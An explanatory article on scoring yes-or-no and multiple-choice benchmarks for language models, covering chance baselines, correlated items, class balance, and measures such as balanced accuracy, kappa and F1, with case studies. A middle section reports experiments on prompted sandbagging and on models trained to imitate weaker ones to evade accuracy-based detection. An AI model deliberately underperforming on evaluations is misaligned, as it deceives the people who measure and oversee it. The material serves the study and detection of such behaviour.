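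To justify such strict requirements, Cavalin and colleagues calculate that a random guesser has a one-in-ten-million chance of answering a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten. This is correct if each guess is independent, but a model may repeat the same lucky guess. In Ovcharov's blind test, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option eight times out of eight far more often than independent guessing could explain. Repeating the questions ruled out random luck, but the model could still have used clues in the options.

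Repeating a yes-or-no item unchanged is even less useful, because a model that always answers "match" passes every match, however often the designer repeats it. The designer needs to combine repetition with pairs of matches and mismatches, as in Mahran's bound.

The scores at the four levels from 50% to 100% are also easier to interpret than the single figure that Cavalin and colleagues derive from their results. This figure is the original score multiplied by a consistency index, which is 1 minus the difference between the original score and the score at 100%. A model with a low original score can't have a large difference. BioMistral therefore gets a higher index than BioMedical Llama3, another medical model (0.73 compared with 0.58), although it keeps a smaller part of its score at full consistency (11 out of 38 points, compared with 31 out of 73).

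### The scoring debate over multiple true-false questions

Exam designers used all-or-nothing scoring of yes-or-no judgments long before AI researchers did. In a multiple true-false question, candidates mark each of several statements as true or false. Any number of the statements can be true, including none or all, and the candidates don't know how many. The format has many other names, including Kprim and Type X. (Test theory calls the whole question an "item", but in the terms used here it is a sample, and each statement is an item.)

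Guessing is hard when the statements are independent, but question writers don't always keep them independent. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, examined 18 such questions from dental exams in Göttingen and found at least one unintended clue in nine of them. The clues they looked for included statements that exclude each other and words such as "never". If exactly one of two contradictory statements must be true, one guess determines both answers, and a guesser passes a five-statement question one time in 16 instead of one in 32.

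The study mainly compared ways to score these questions, applying nearly all of the 27 methods described in the literature to the same 828 student answers. The average score was 51% with all-or-nothing scoring and 86% with equal credit for each statement. The pass mark at Göttingen is 60% whatever the method, so the average student would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The students' mistakes also seem to cluster somewhat. If errors were independent, students with 86% accuracy would get every statement right on only 47% of five-statement questions and 41% of six-statement questions, below the 51% observed.

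All-or-nothing scoring also discards information. Lahner, Lorwald and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple true-false items*, compared three rules on 998 questions with four statements each, from 37 medical exams. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks the candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coin-flip column below follows from the rules, and the other figures are their results:

| Rule | Coin-flip score | Average score | Reliability | Questions needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
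|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point if all four are right, otherwise nothing | 6% | 50% | 0.70 | 103 |
| As above, but half a point for three right | 19% | 66% | 0.75 | 75 |
| A quarter of a point for each right answer | 50% | 82% | 0.75 | 74 |

Lahner and colleagues recommend the half-point rule. It is about as reliable as giving credit for every statement, and it works better for both easy and difficult questions. It also keeps the coin-flip score fairly low, so it is a good compromise for benchmarks too.

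*A Brief Report on a Comparison of Six Scoring Methods* (Tsai and Suen, 1993) reports no statistically significant differences in reliability among the six methods. *Relation between examinees' true knowledge and examination scores* (Raupach, Wiegand and Kanzow, 2021), a systematic review, found no consensus on the best method.

### Choosing the number of items

There is no standard minimum number of items per sample. VisFactor uses groups of four, five and eight items, and Cavalin and colleagues use up to 26 variants of a five-option question. A sensible number depends first on whether passes on individual samples matter.

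Researchers who only want an average over the whole benchmark may not need to bundle items. They can score each judgment separately, report the TPR and TNR, and correct for guessing. Bundling makes sense when the sample is the natural unit, for instance when a report is only useful if all of its claims are correct, or when passing a single sample has consequences.

The designer first has to decide how many lucky passes are acceptable across the whole benchmark. Even with a limit of 5% per sample, lucky passes become likely when there are many samples. If a sample passes only when every answer is correct, a coin flipper has a 72% chance of passing at least one of 40 five-item samples. Lowering that chance to below 5% takes ten items per sample.

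Next, the designer should work out the best guesser's pass rate for the actual design, accounting for the match ratio, any quota the model could know and any items whose answers depend on each other. Four statements that follow from one guess count as one item. If the resulting k is too large, balancing the labels usually helps more than lowering the pass mark.

The designer should then calculate how often a good model would pass. If a model with 90% accuracy would pass only a third of the samples, allowing one mistake in ten may be better than requiring a perfect result. There must also be enough samples to compare models usefully.

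However many items the designer puts in each sample, publishing the verdict on every item lets others regroup the items and apply a different pass mark. They can't do this with only the share of samples passed.

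## Reading scores close to chance and below it

A model that gets 55% of balanced yes-or-no items right may have a little skill, or it may have guessed and been lucky. A binomial test gives the probability that a coin flipper would do at least as well. On n items there are 2ⁿ equally likely series of right and wrong guesses, and C(n, i) of them contain exactly i right ones, so

P(at least r right) = [C(n, r) + C(n, r + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

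A model that guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions has a 2.1% chance (21,700/1,048,576) of getting 15 or more right, and a 5.8% chance of getting 14 or more right. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, so 15 is the lowest significant score on 20 questions.

| Items | Lowest significant score | How often a coin flipper reaches it | How often a model with 60% accuracy reaches it |
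|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 2.1% | 13% |
| 100 | 59 (59%) | 4.4% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 527 (52.7%) | 4.7% | almost always |

A model that is right 60% of the time will usually miss the threshold for beating chance on a 20-item benchmark, and will miss it more than a third of the time on 100 items. A score "no better than chance" on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is guessing.

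These thresholds apply only to testing whether a model beats chance. A test for scores either above or below chance has to split the 5% between the two directions, which gives thresholds of 61 and 39 on 100 items. The thresholds also assume balanced labels. At a match ratio of 0.6, a model can get 60 of 100 items right by always giving the more common answer.

### Items that go right or wrong together

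The binomial test assumes that items are independent, but items in the same sample often aren't. If a sample contains five claims about one program, a model that misreads the program will probably get several of them wrong.

The within-sample correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the items in a sample are always all right or all wrong. For a sample of m items, correlation multiplies the variance of the number of right answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The benchmark then carries as much information as a smaller number of independent items:

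effective number of items = number of items / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 samples have five items each and the correlation between items in the same sample is 0.3, the 500 items are equivalent to 500/2.2, or about 227, independent items. The standard error of a score near 50% rises from 2.2 to 3.3 points, and the lowest score significantly above chance rises from 53.8% to about 55.5%.

VisFactor is an extreme case because it groups four statements about the same two figures. A guesser who answers consistently gets all four right or all four wrong, so the 128 judgments in the Shape Memory Test amount to only 32 independent guesses. GPT-4.1 passed 17 of the 32 groups, and such a guesser would do at least as well 43% of the time.

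A guesser's results within a sample are correlated only if the sample's labels are. If the designer shuffles equal numbers of matches and mismatches across all the samples, even a model that always gives the same answer gets about as many full samples right as a coin flipper, and the ordinary test is fine. For a model with some skill, correlation still widens the margin of error around its score and around any difference between two models. When ρ is unknown, researchers can use a bootstrap, in which they redraw whole samples at random thousands of times and recalculate the score each time to see how much it varies.

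### The best of many guessers

Researchers often try many prompts and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024) argue in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that this result should be compared with the best score from the same number of random guessers.

Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right. If t guessers work independently, the probability that the best of them gets at most k right is F(k)ᵗ, which determines the best guesser's average score. On 100 balanced items, a single coin flipper averages 50%, but the best of 10 averages about 58% and the best of 200 about 64%. At least one of 10 coin flippers reaches 59, the threshold for a single guesser, in 36% of cases, so the lowest significant score for the best of 10 rises to 64.

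Larger benchmarks mostly solve this problem. According to Yauney and Mimno, the best of 10,000 guessers on 1,000 items would still score lower, on average, than the best of 10 guessers on 100 items.

They applied the stronger baseline to six language models with about seven billion parameters each, on 16 multiple-choice tasks of at most 200 questions. Each prompt contained one, two or four worked examples, which gave 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. For nearly all of these combinations, they tried 200 different choices of examples and kept the best score. The best score beat the usual chance level in 255 combinations, but in 56 of those (22%) it didn't beat the average best score of the same number of random guessers. On a task about logical fallacies, this happened in 12 of the 18 combinations.

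The stronger baseline may be slightly too strict because it assumes independent guessers. A model that is guessing may give similar answers under many of the prompts, so 200 prompts give it fewer than 200 independent chances to be lucky. When the labels are unbalanced, the stronger baseline can instead be too lenient, since one of the prompts may lead the model to give the more common answer every time. It is cleaner to choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another. The second score is a single attempt, so the ordinary baseline applies.

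### Nineteen models and 92 pairs of research proposals

The same problem arises when researchers test many models and single out the best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge ideas for AI safety research. A model sees two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher scored higher. Guessing gets half of the 92 pairs right on average.

The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, with about 55 right answers out of 92. This is the lowest statistically significant score, which a coin flipper would reach about 4% of the time. But among 19 coin flippers, at least one would reach it about half the time. On average, the best of the 19 coin flippers would score about 60% and the worst about 40%, so guessing would produce roughly the same spread as the models' scores.

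This calculation is approximate. Baig and colleagues averaged each score over two versions of the prompt, which removes some of the luck. But the pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as 10 pairs. If a model happens to rate a proposal highly and the researchers also liked it, the model can get every pair containing that proposal right, so there are effectively fewer than 92 independent items.

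There is better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different research questions, Baig and colleagues report 69% accuracy, or about 51 right answers. A coin flipper does that well about one time in 1,000, and the best of 19 coin flippers does so less than 2% of the time. The overlapping proposals weaken this result too, as does using a favourable subset of 74 of the 92 pairs, but luck alone seems an unlikely explanation.

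The scores don't show whether the other 18 models have any skill. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and a model with a true accuracy of 60% would reach the threshold of 55 only 56% of the time. The gap between the models and people is clearer. Other researchers agreed with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time, well above the models' scores.

### Undecided pairs and missing answers

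A model can also look much better than chance if the score leaves out the cases it couldn't decide. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true. They tested it on 200 true statements from recent papers and a corrupted version of each. The model judged all 400 statements separately, and the researchers compared its two verdicts on each pair.

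On 41% of the pairs, Euston gave different verdicts to the two statements, and in 84.1% of these cases it called the right one true. On the other pairs it gave both statements the same verdict, so it hadn't told them apart. Counting these ties as half a point, which is what a guess would earn on average, gives a very different result:

| Euston's verdicts | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Different, and both right | 69 | 69 |
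| Different, and both wrong | 13 | 0 |
| The same for both statements | 118 | 59 |
| Total | 200 | 128 (64.0%) |

Both percentages are correct, but 84.1% applies only to pairs in which the model gave the two statements different verdicts. In an extreme case, a model might judge both statements correctly in 10 of the 200 pairs and give both statements the same verdict in the other 190. It would be right on 100% of the pairs with different verdicts and score 52.5% overall.

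Euston is clearly better than chance. It got both statements right on 69 of the 200 pairs, while by Mahran's bound a model that judges the statements separately but can't tell true from corrupted ones would average at most 50. Euston is still a poor filter, because it rejects 51.5% of the true statements along with 79% of the corrupted ones.

Cheng and colleagues' starting model scored 29.5% on the 400 statements, which random guessing would almost never produce. The score was this low because the model ran out of space before giving a readable verdict on 38% of the statements, and the scoring program counted these as errors. Of the 248 verdicts it did give, 118 (47.6%) were right, which is consistent with guessing. More than half of the 34-point improvement from training came from the model learning to finish with a verdict.

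### Why it takes knowledge to score far below chance

If a model gives a valid answer to every item and scores far below 50% on balanced labels, its answers must be related to the correct labels. Reversing every answer would turn a score of 20% into 80%, so a model needs as much information to score 20% as to score 80%.

Psychologists use this idea in symptom validity tests, which help detect feigned impairment. Suppose someone who claims to have lost their memory looks at 100 pictures and then has to pick each one out of a pair. A person who remembers nothing will get about 50 right, and would score 41 or lower 4.4% of the time, but 30 or lower only about once in 25,000 tests. Someone who scores 30 has almost certainly recognised some of the pictures and deliberately chosen the wrong picture in those pairs.

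A score near 50% doesn't show that someone is honest. Even people who feign impairment rarely score below chance, and a person can pretend not to know the answers by guessing.

Balanced labels are essential here as well, since on unbalanced ones a model that always gives the rarer answer also scores below 50%.

### Models told to underperform

AI researchers would like a similar test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried one on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They answered 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. The questions came from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and had ten options, so chance accuracy was 10%.

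Cacioli told the models that they were being evaluated and should deliberately underperform, as if they were much weaker. There were 12 combinations of model and subject, and in none of them was the score significantly below chance. The lowest was Llama's 15.6% in law. The results for economics are typical:

| Instruction | Qwen | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 54.6% | 49.2% | 52.2% |
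| Deliberately underperform | 54.8% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Pick the option least likely to be correct | 2.4% | 24.7% | 3.0% |

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform, and gave the same answers as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. The last row shows that they could avoid right answers, though. Llama followed the instruction, but mainly by favoring certain positions in the list. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. In physics, favoring E raised its accuracy by 32.7 points on questions where E was right.

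In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the options at E and F were simply more tempting. The same models answered the same 2,000 questions again, both in the original order and with the options moved along by one to nine places. When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the move. In the new order, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

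The pattern was less clear on individual questions. Llama chose the same letter in both orders only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for position-based answering. The content of the options evidently still affected its answers, and it leaned towards the right ones even when it was supposed to do badly. If it had picked E half the time regardless of the options, it would have been right on about 50% of the questions with the answer at E, but it was right on 72%.

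A score below chance is also harder to interpret when a question has ten options. To get the question wrong on purpose, a model only has to recognise one of the nine wrong options, which it can often do without knowing the right one. On a yes-or-no item, a model that recognises the wrong answer also knows the right one.

On yes-or-no items, the counterpart of always choosing E is always giving the same verdict. When the labels are balanced, this scores 50%, so it looks like ignorance if researchers report only accuracy. The true positive and true negative rates would reveal the pattern, which would be most suspicious in a model that normally does well on the same items.

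These experiments tested one kind of instruction on three small models, and only one model followed it. Larger models may well be better at deliberately avoiding right answers. They may also be better at hiding that they are doing so. Cacioli points to an earlier exercise in which models trained to sandbag imitated the scores of weaker models well enough to defeat accuracy-based detection. A model that imitates a weaker one in this way need not score below chance.

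### Other reasons for a score below 50%

A score can fall below chance because of missing answers. This explanation is the easiest to rule out, by recalculating the score without them, as Cheng and colleagues did. Deliberate avoidance is another possible explanation, but usually not the first to check.

Luck could also explain a score below chance. When Sarah Wang reran TASTE with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 pairs, random guessing gets 37 or fewer right about 4% of the time, so a score above 37 (40%) wouldn't be significantly below chance. Even a score of 37 would be weak evidence, because the lowest of three random guessers gets 37 or fewer about 11% of the time. If the low score was luck, it should return to about 50% on new items.

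Misleading items can push a score below chance however many items a benchmark has, and TASTE seems to contain some. If Fable 5's 60% overall and its 69% on the 74 pairs from different research questions come from the same runs, it got only about four of the remaining 18 pairs right. Random guessing would do that badly 1.5% of the time. In these 18 pairs, both proposals responded to the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered that question, although the instructions told them not to. When they removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. The models were applying the wrong standard rather than recognizing the preferred answer and avoiding it.

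Designers can also select for such items. Ovcharov's filter removed the legal questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess blind, so Haiku scored below chance on the rest.

Wrong labels usually pull scores towards 50%. They push a good model below 50% only if the share of matches with wrong labels and the share of mismatches with wrong labels add up to more than 100%. This happens, for example, when a scoring program swaps the two labels. Every good model will then score far below 50%, and the best ones will score lowest.

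The best evidence that a model is deliberately avoiding correct answers comes from changing the instructions while keeping the items the same. In economics, Qwen answered 54.6% of the questions correctly when asked for the right option and 2.4% when asked for the least likely one, so neither the labels nor the items can explain the low score. If a model is suspected of sandbagging without being told to, researchers have to find out which conditions raise its accuracy, for instance by varying whether the prompt mentions an evaluation or what a good score would lead to. If accuracy on the same balanced items changes from well above 50% to well below it, and all the answers are readable, the model is very probably using information about the correct answers to select wrong ones.

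## How class balance and answer bias change measured accuracy

Suppose a model accepts 95% of the right answers it sees but rejects only 40% of the wrong ones. Because accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR, its score depends on the match ratio p:

| Match ratio | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 | 67.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 | 51% |

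The model behaves the same way in all three rows, but it looks fairly competent when most of the benchmark's answers are right and close to useless when most are wrong.

Balancing the labels exposes the model's bias toward "match", because the false acceptance rate then counts as much as the false rejection rate. It doesn't remove the bias, since the model still accepts 60% of the wrong answers. Readers also can't tell from the score of 67.5% which error the model makes more often. A model with a TPR of 40% and a TNR of 95% would get the same score on the balanced test, although it would reject 60% of the correct answers and accept only 5% of the wrong ones.

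The match ratio can also determine which of two models scores higher. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge about 1,300 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites and in desktop software. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of the successful attempts and rejected 40% of the failed ones. GPT-5 accepted 86% and rejected 78%. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 60% and GPT-5's was 81%, which corresponds to a match ratio of about 0.36. If 90% of the attempts had been successful, the same rates would have given GPT-4.1 Mini 90% and GPT-5 85%. They would tie at a match ratio of about 0.79.

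### Balanced accuracy, J, kappa and F1

Researchers use several other measures to get around this problem. They differ in what they give a constant answerer:

- Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, gives it 50%.
- Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is TPR + TNR − 1. It is 0 for a constant answerer and 1 for a perfect judge. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two always rank models identically.
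- Cohen's kappa is (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is the accuracy the model would have if someone shuffled its answers among the items. If the model answers "match" on a share m of the items, this is p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m). Shuffling a constant answerer's verdicts changes nothing, so its kappa is 0.
- F1 can be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). A model that always answers "match" gets 2p/(1 + p), and one that always answers "mismatch" gets 0.

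On an even test, accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, so it equals balanced accuracy, and J = 2 × accuracy − 1. This is also the formula for correcting for guessing when the baseline is a coin flip. Chance agreement is 1/2 whatever m is, so kappa also equals J, but F1 generally does not.

The next table compares the model from the beginning of this section with one that always answers "match":

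| Measure | Model, p = 0.8 | Model, p = 0.5 | Model, p = 0.2 | Always "match", p = 0.8 | Always "match", p = 0.5 | Always "match", p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 67.5% | 51% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| J | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

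Kappa is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, but for a model with some skill it still varies with the match ratio. F1 is worse because its formula leaves out true negatives, so rejecting a wrong answer earns no direct credit. On an even test with "match" as the positive label, always answering "match" scores 0.67, flipping a coin scores 0.5, and always answering "mismatch" scores 0. F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. The model in the table has an F1 of 0.75 on the even test if "match" is positive and 0.55 if "mismatch" is.

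In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing an automatic judge. In their example, two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B finds 57% and wrongly flags 8%. Judge B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a higher F1, but Judge A has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7%, higher than either judge.

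One drawback of balanced accuracy is that it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. In another of their examples, one judge finds 20% of the violations and never raises a false alarm, while the other finds 25% and wrongly flags 2.5% of the harmless responses. The second judge has slightly higher balanced accuracy (61% against 60%), but someone who bans users based on the judge's decisions might reasonably prefer the first.

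Balanced accuracy is a good headline figure, but readers also need the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) next to it. Collot and colleagues argue against reporting only the two rates, since one judge may be better on one and worse on the other, which leaves the choice between judges open. But that choice is open until someone decides how much each kind of error matters.

### VerifierBench and the programs that reject everything

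Wrong answers make up more than two thirds of VerifierBench, which Yin and colleagues published in October 2026. The benchmark tests how well AI agents write verifiers. An agent receives the instructions and software environment for a task, such as changing a customer's order or fixing a bug. It then writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution, and the researchers run this program on test cases the agent has never seen.

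The 222 tasks have 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid cases. The valid cases are one reference solution per task and 1,344 variants, which change the formatting or reach the goal in another way. The invalid cases are 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks, which fake signs of success or exploit gaps in the checking. The match ratio is therefore 0.31, and a program that always returned FAIL would be right on 69% of the cases.

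Yin and colleagues avoid rewarding this by using TPR + TNR − 100, with both rates in percent. This equals 100 × J, so always rejecting scores 0. They calculate the rates for each task and then average them, so a task with many cases counts no more than one with few. A crash or an unreadable verdict counts as an error.

The labels needed checking as well, because the tasks come from existing benchmarks whose own verifiers can be faulty. The researchers kept a task only if it passed six checks:

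1. The original verifier gives every case the intended label.
2. It gives the same verdict when it runs again.
3. Every recorded verdict belongs to the right case and the right version of the verifier.
4. No two cases in a task look identical to a verifier but have opposite labels.
5. The cases expose programs that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution.
6. Whenever the researchers disable or alter one rule in the original verifier, the verdict on at least one case changes.

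Of the original 267 tasks, 45 were dropped, including all 37 from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In 35 of those 37, the scoring program had counted skipped tests as passed.

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The TNR ranged from 79% to 96% and the TPR from 21% to 70%. The last column of this table applies each model's rates to the actual mix of cases:

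| Model | TPR | TNR | VerifierBench score | Accuracy at a match ratio of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 | 67% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 68% |
| Always FAIL | 0% | 100% | 0 | 69% |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are practically tied on the benchmark's score, but plain accuracy would put GPT-5.6 Sol almost five points ahead because it rejects more answers. The two weakest models would score slightly below a program that rejects every answer on that measure.

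Plain accuracy could also hide a large change in one model. When Qwen3.7 Plus ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, instead of the software used for the main comparison, its TNR rose from 82.6% to 92.1% and its TPR fell from 57.6% to 34.0%. Its VerifierBench score dropped by 14 points, but its plain accuracy at a match ratio of 0.31 would have dropped by less than one point.

The low TPRs come mainly from programs that rejected everything, rather than from verifiers that were somewhat too strict on every task. For nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that returned FAIL on every case of their task. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs did this. The remaining programs wrongly rejected only about 3% of the valid solutions. A TPR of 67% therefore means that the model usually writes a good verifier but writes a useless one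 about a third of the time.

A single mistaken rule can make a verifier reject every valid solution. In a banking task, an agent listed the tools a solution may use but left out a harmless query for looking up disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so its verifier rejected them all. In a shop task, an agent's verifier identified office items by keyword but did not cover headphones, and it also rejected all nine valid solutions. Some agents had tested their verifiers only on solutions that happened to satisfy the mistaken rule, and others had submitted theirs without ever seeing a valid solution pass. Running each verifier on one independently written valid solution would have caught many of these failures.

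### Models that accept too much

The judges that Andrade and colleagues tested had the opposite bias. These models judged screenshots and actions directly instead of writing programs to do it. In all 14 configurations, the TPR (80% to 96%) was higher than the TNR (34% to 78%). The researchers call this agreement bias. The models often wrote reasoning that justified a failed run.

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped. On failed runs in one of the two environments, a single verdict was right only 48% of the time, and a majority vote can't correct verdicts that are wrong more often than right. Adding "partial success", which the researchers counted as a failure, to the choice between success and failure raised the TNR in that environment from 36% to 47%.

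A better remedy was to have the model describe what a successful run would look like before it saw the run. GPT-4.1 Mini's TNR rose from 40% to 65%, while its TPR fell only from 96% to 92%. J rose from 0.36 to 0.57, so the model became better at telling success from failure, not just stricter.

That distinction matters in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied models checking their own answers to questions about medical images. The study tested six fairly small open models on five sets of questions, for 30 combinations. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether its answer was correct. On average the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

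The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers and also rejected some of the right ones, so their balanced accuracy was only 52% to 60%, depending on the questions. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set for the models, they accepted about 80% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues then built a stricter procedure, in which the model has to name a visible detail that would separate its answer from a rival answer, then look for that detail without knowing which answer was its own. On MedXpertQA, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 76% to 42%, but it also cut the share of right answers accepted from 80% to 46%. Balanced accuracy stayed at 52% because the models had only become more likely to reject answers, whether right or wrong. On another set, PMC-VQA, balanced accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, so the procedure did improve their judgment there. Reporting only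 the share of wrong answers accepted would have made the procedure look successful on both sets.

TNR also depends on which model made the mistakes. When the researchers showed each model mistakes by all six models, every model was more likely to accept its own. A TNR measured on other models' mistakes therefore probably overstates how well a model will catch its own.

### Bias toward a word or toward a verdict

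Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found no general preference for "yes" among the 29 models they tested. They asked the models about simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". For example, one item states that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be there. The researchers asked about both valid and invalid inferences, each in a positive form ("Is it true that...?") and a negative one ("Is it false that...?"). The right answer is "yes" for a valid inference in the positive form and for an invalid one in the negative form.

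Fifteen of the models did better on questions where "yes" was right, and 14 did better where "no" was right. The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family, where the models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters leaned toward "yes" and those with 4 and 14 billion leaned toward "no".

Hasan and colleagues score each model by its competence floor, the lower of its accuracies on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a coin flip scores 0.5. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 54.8% of all questions correctly, but its floor was only 0.095 because it answered "yes" to nearly every question.

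Only nine of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reaches 0.675. The researchers say that only these nine exceed random chance, which goes too far. GPT-5.4 Mini was right on 45.5% of the "yes" questions and about 80% of the "no" questions. Its floor is below 0.5, but its balanced accuracy is 63%, which a coin flip would not reach on thousands of questions. The floor is a good alarm for answer bias and a poor test of whether a model knows anything. (The models also had to answer without reasoning first, as far as their settings allowed, so they might do better in normal use.)

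Negative questions, which ask whether a claim is false, can distinguish a model that tends to say "yes" from one that is too willing to approve answers. Most yes-or-no benchmarks can't do this because "yes" always means "this answer is right". DeepSeek-R1 32B accepted 95% of the valid inferences in the positive form, but it also said "yes" to most of the negative questions about them, so it was right on only 9% of those. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds the order of the options as another possible cause of bias and recommends varying all of these factors independently. A benchmark of program outputs could ask "Is this output correct?" for half of the items and "Is this output wrong?" for the other half, with both labels equally common in each half.

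### An F1 score that follows the number of alarms

Bias toward one verdict can dominate a whole field's results if researchers report F1. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) argue this about benchmarks for finding security holes in code in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. These benchmarks pair each vulnerable function with its fixed version. The model sees one function at a time and should flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one.

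The researchers ran seven models on six sets of pairs. Across the 42 combinations, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions of a function, and only 0.16 with how often it judged both correctly. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

They recommend a net score: the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it gets exactly the wrong way round. This is J in another form. A model flags the vulnerable version in the pairs it gets right and in those where it flags both, and it flags the fixed version in the pairs it reverses and in those where it flags both. Subtracting one from the other cancels the pairs with two flags. On the researchers' own set of 1,000 pairs, four of the models did as follows:

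| Model | Flagged both | Both right | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 0.09 | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 0.22 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 0.16 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 0.07 | 0.524 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.667 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but less than half of Grok 4.3's net score. A program that flags every function has a higher F1 than Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers included 61 further open models, they couldn't distinguish the net scores of 37 of the 68 models from zero.

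These low scores show that a high F1 on such a benchmark is almost no evidence of skill unless the paper also reports how often the model flags functions as vulnerable. They don't necessarily mean that the models have no knowledge of security. Some functions are vulnerable only because of the code that calls them, which the models weren't given, and nobody measured how well people do on these pairs.

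### How a program reads "yes" and "no"

Scoring software can also cause answer bias. Many evaluation programs compare the scores a model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token (a word or piece of a word), instead of having it write out an answer. But a model's vocabulary can contain several versions of "yes", with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front.

In an audit from October 2026, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran the vision model LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 of POPE's questions about objects in photographs. The model's answer always began with "Yes" or "No" with a capital letter and a space in front. One way of reading the answers compares only the lower-case versions without a space, which the model never produced. Another compares the highest score among four versions of "yes" with the highest among four versions of "no". For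 the adversarial questions, the same run gives two very different results:

| | Comparing all eight tokens | Comparing two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions read as "yes" | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| TPR | 78.3% | 95.9% |
| TNR | 87.9% | 43.9% |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| F1 | 0.822 | 0.761 |

The two-token method changed 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers to "yes", which made a model with a slight bias toward "no" look like one that answers "yes" to nearly everything. Accuracy dropped by 13 points, but F1 dropped by only six because it doesn't count the lost true negatives.

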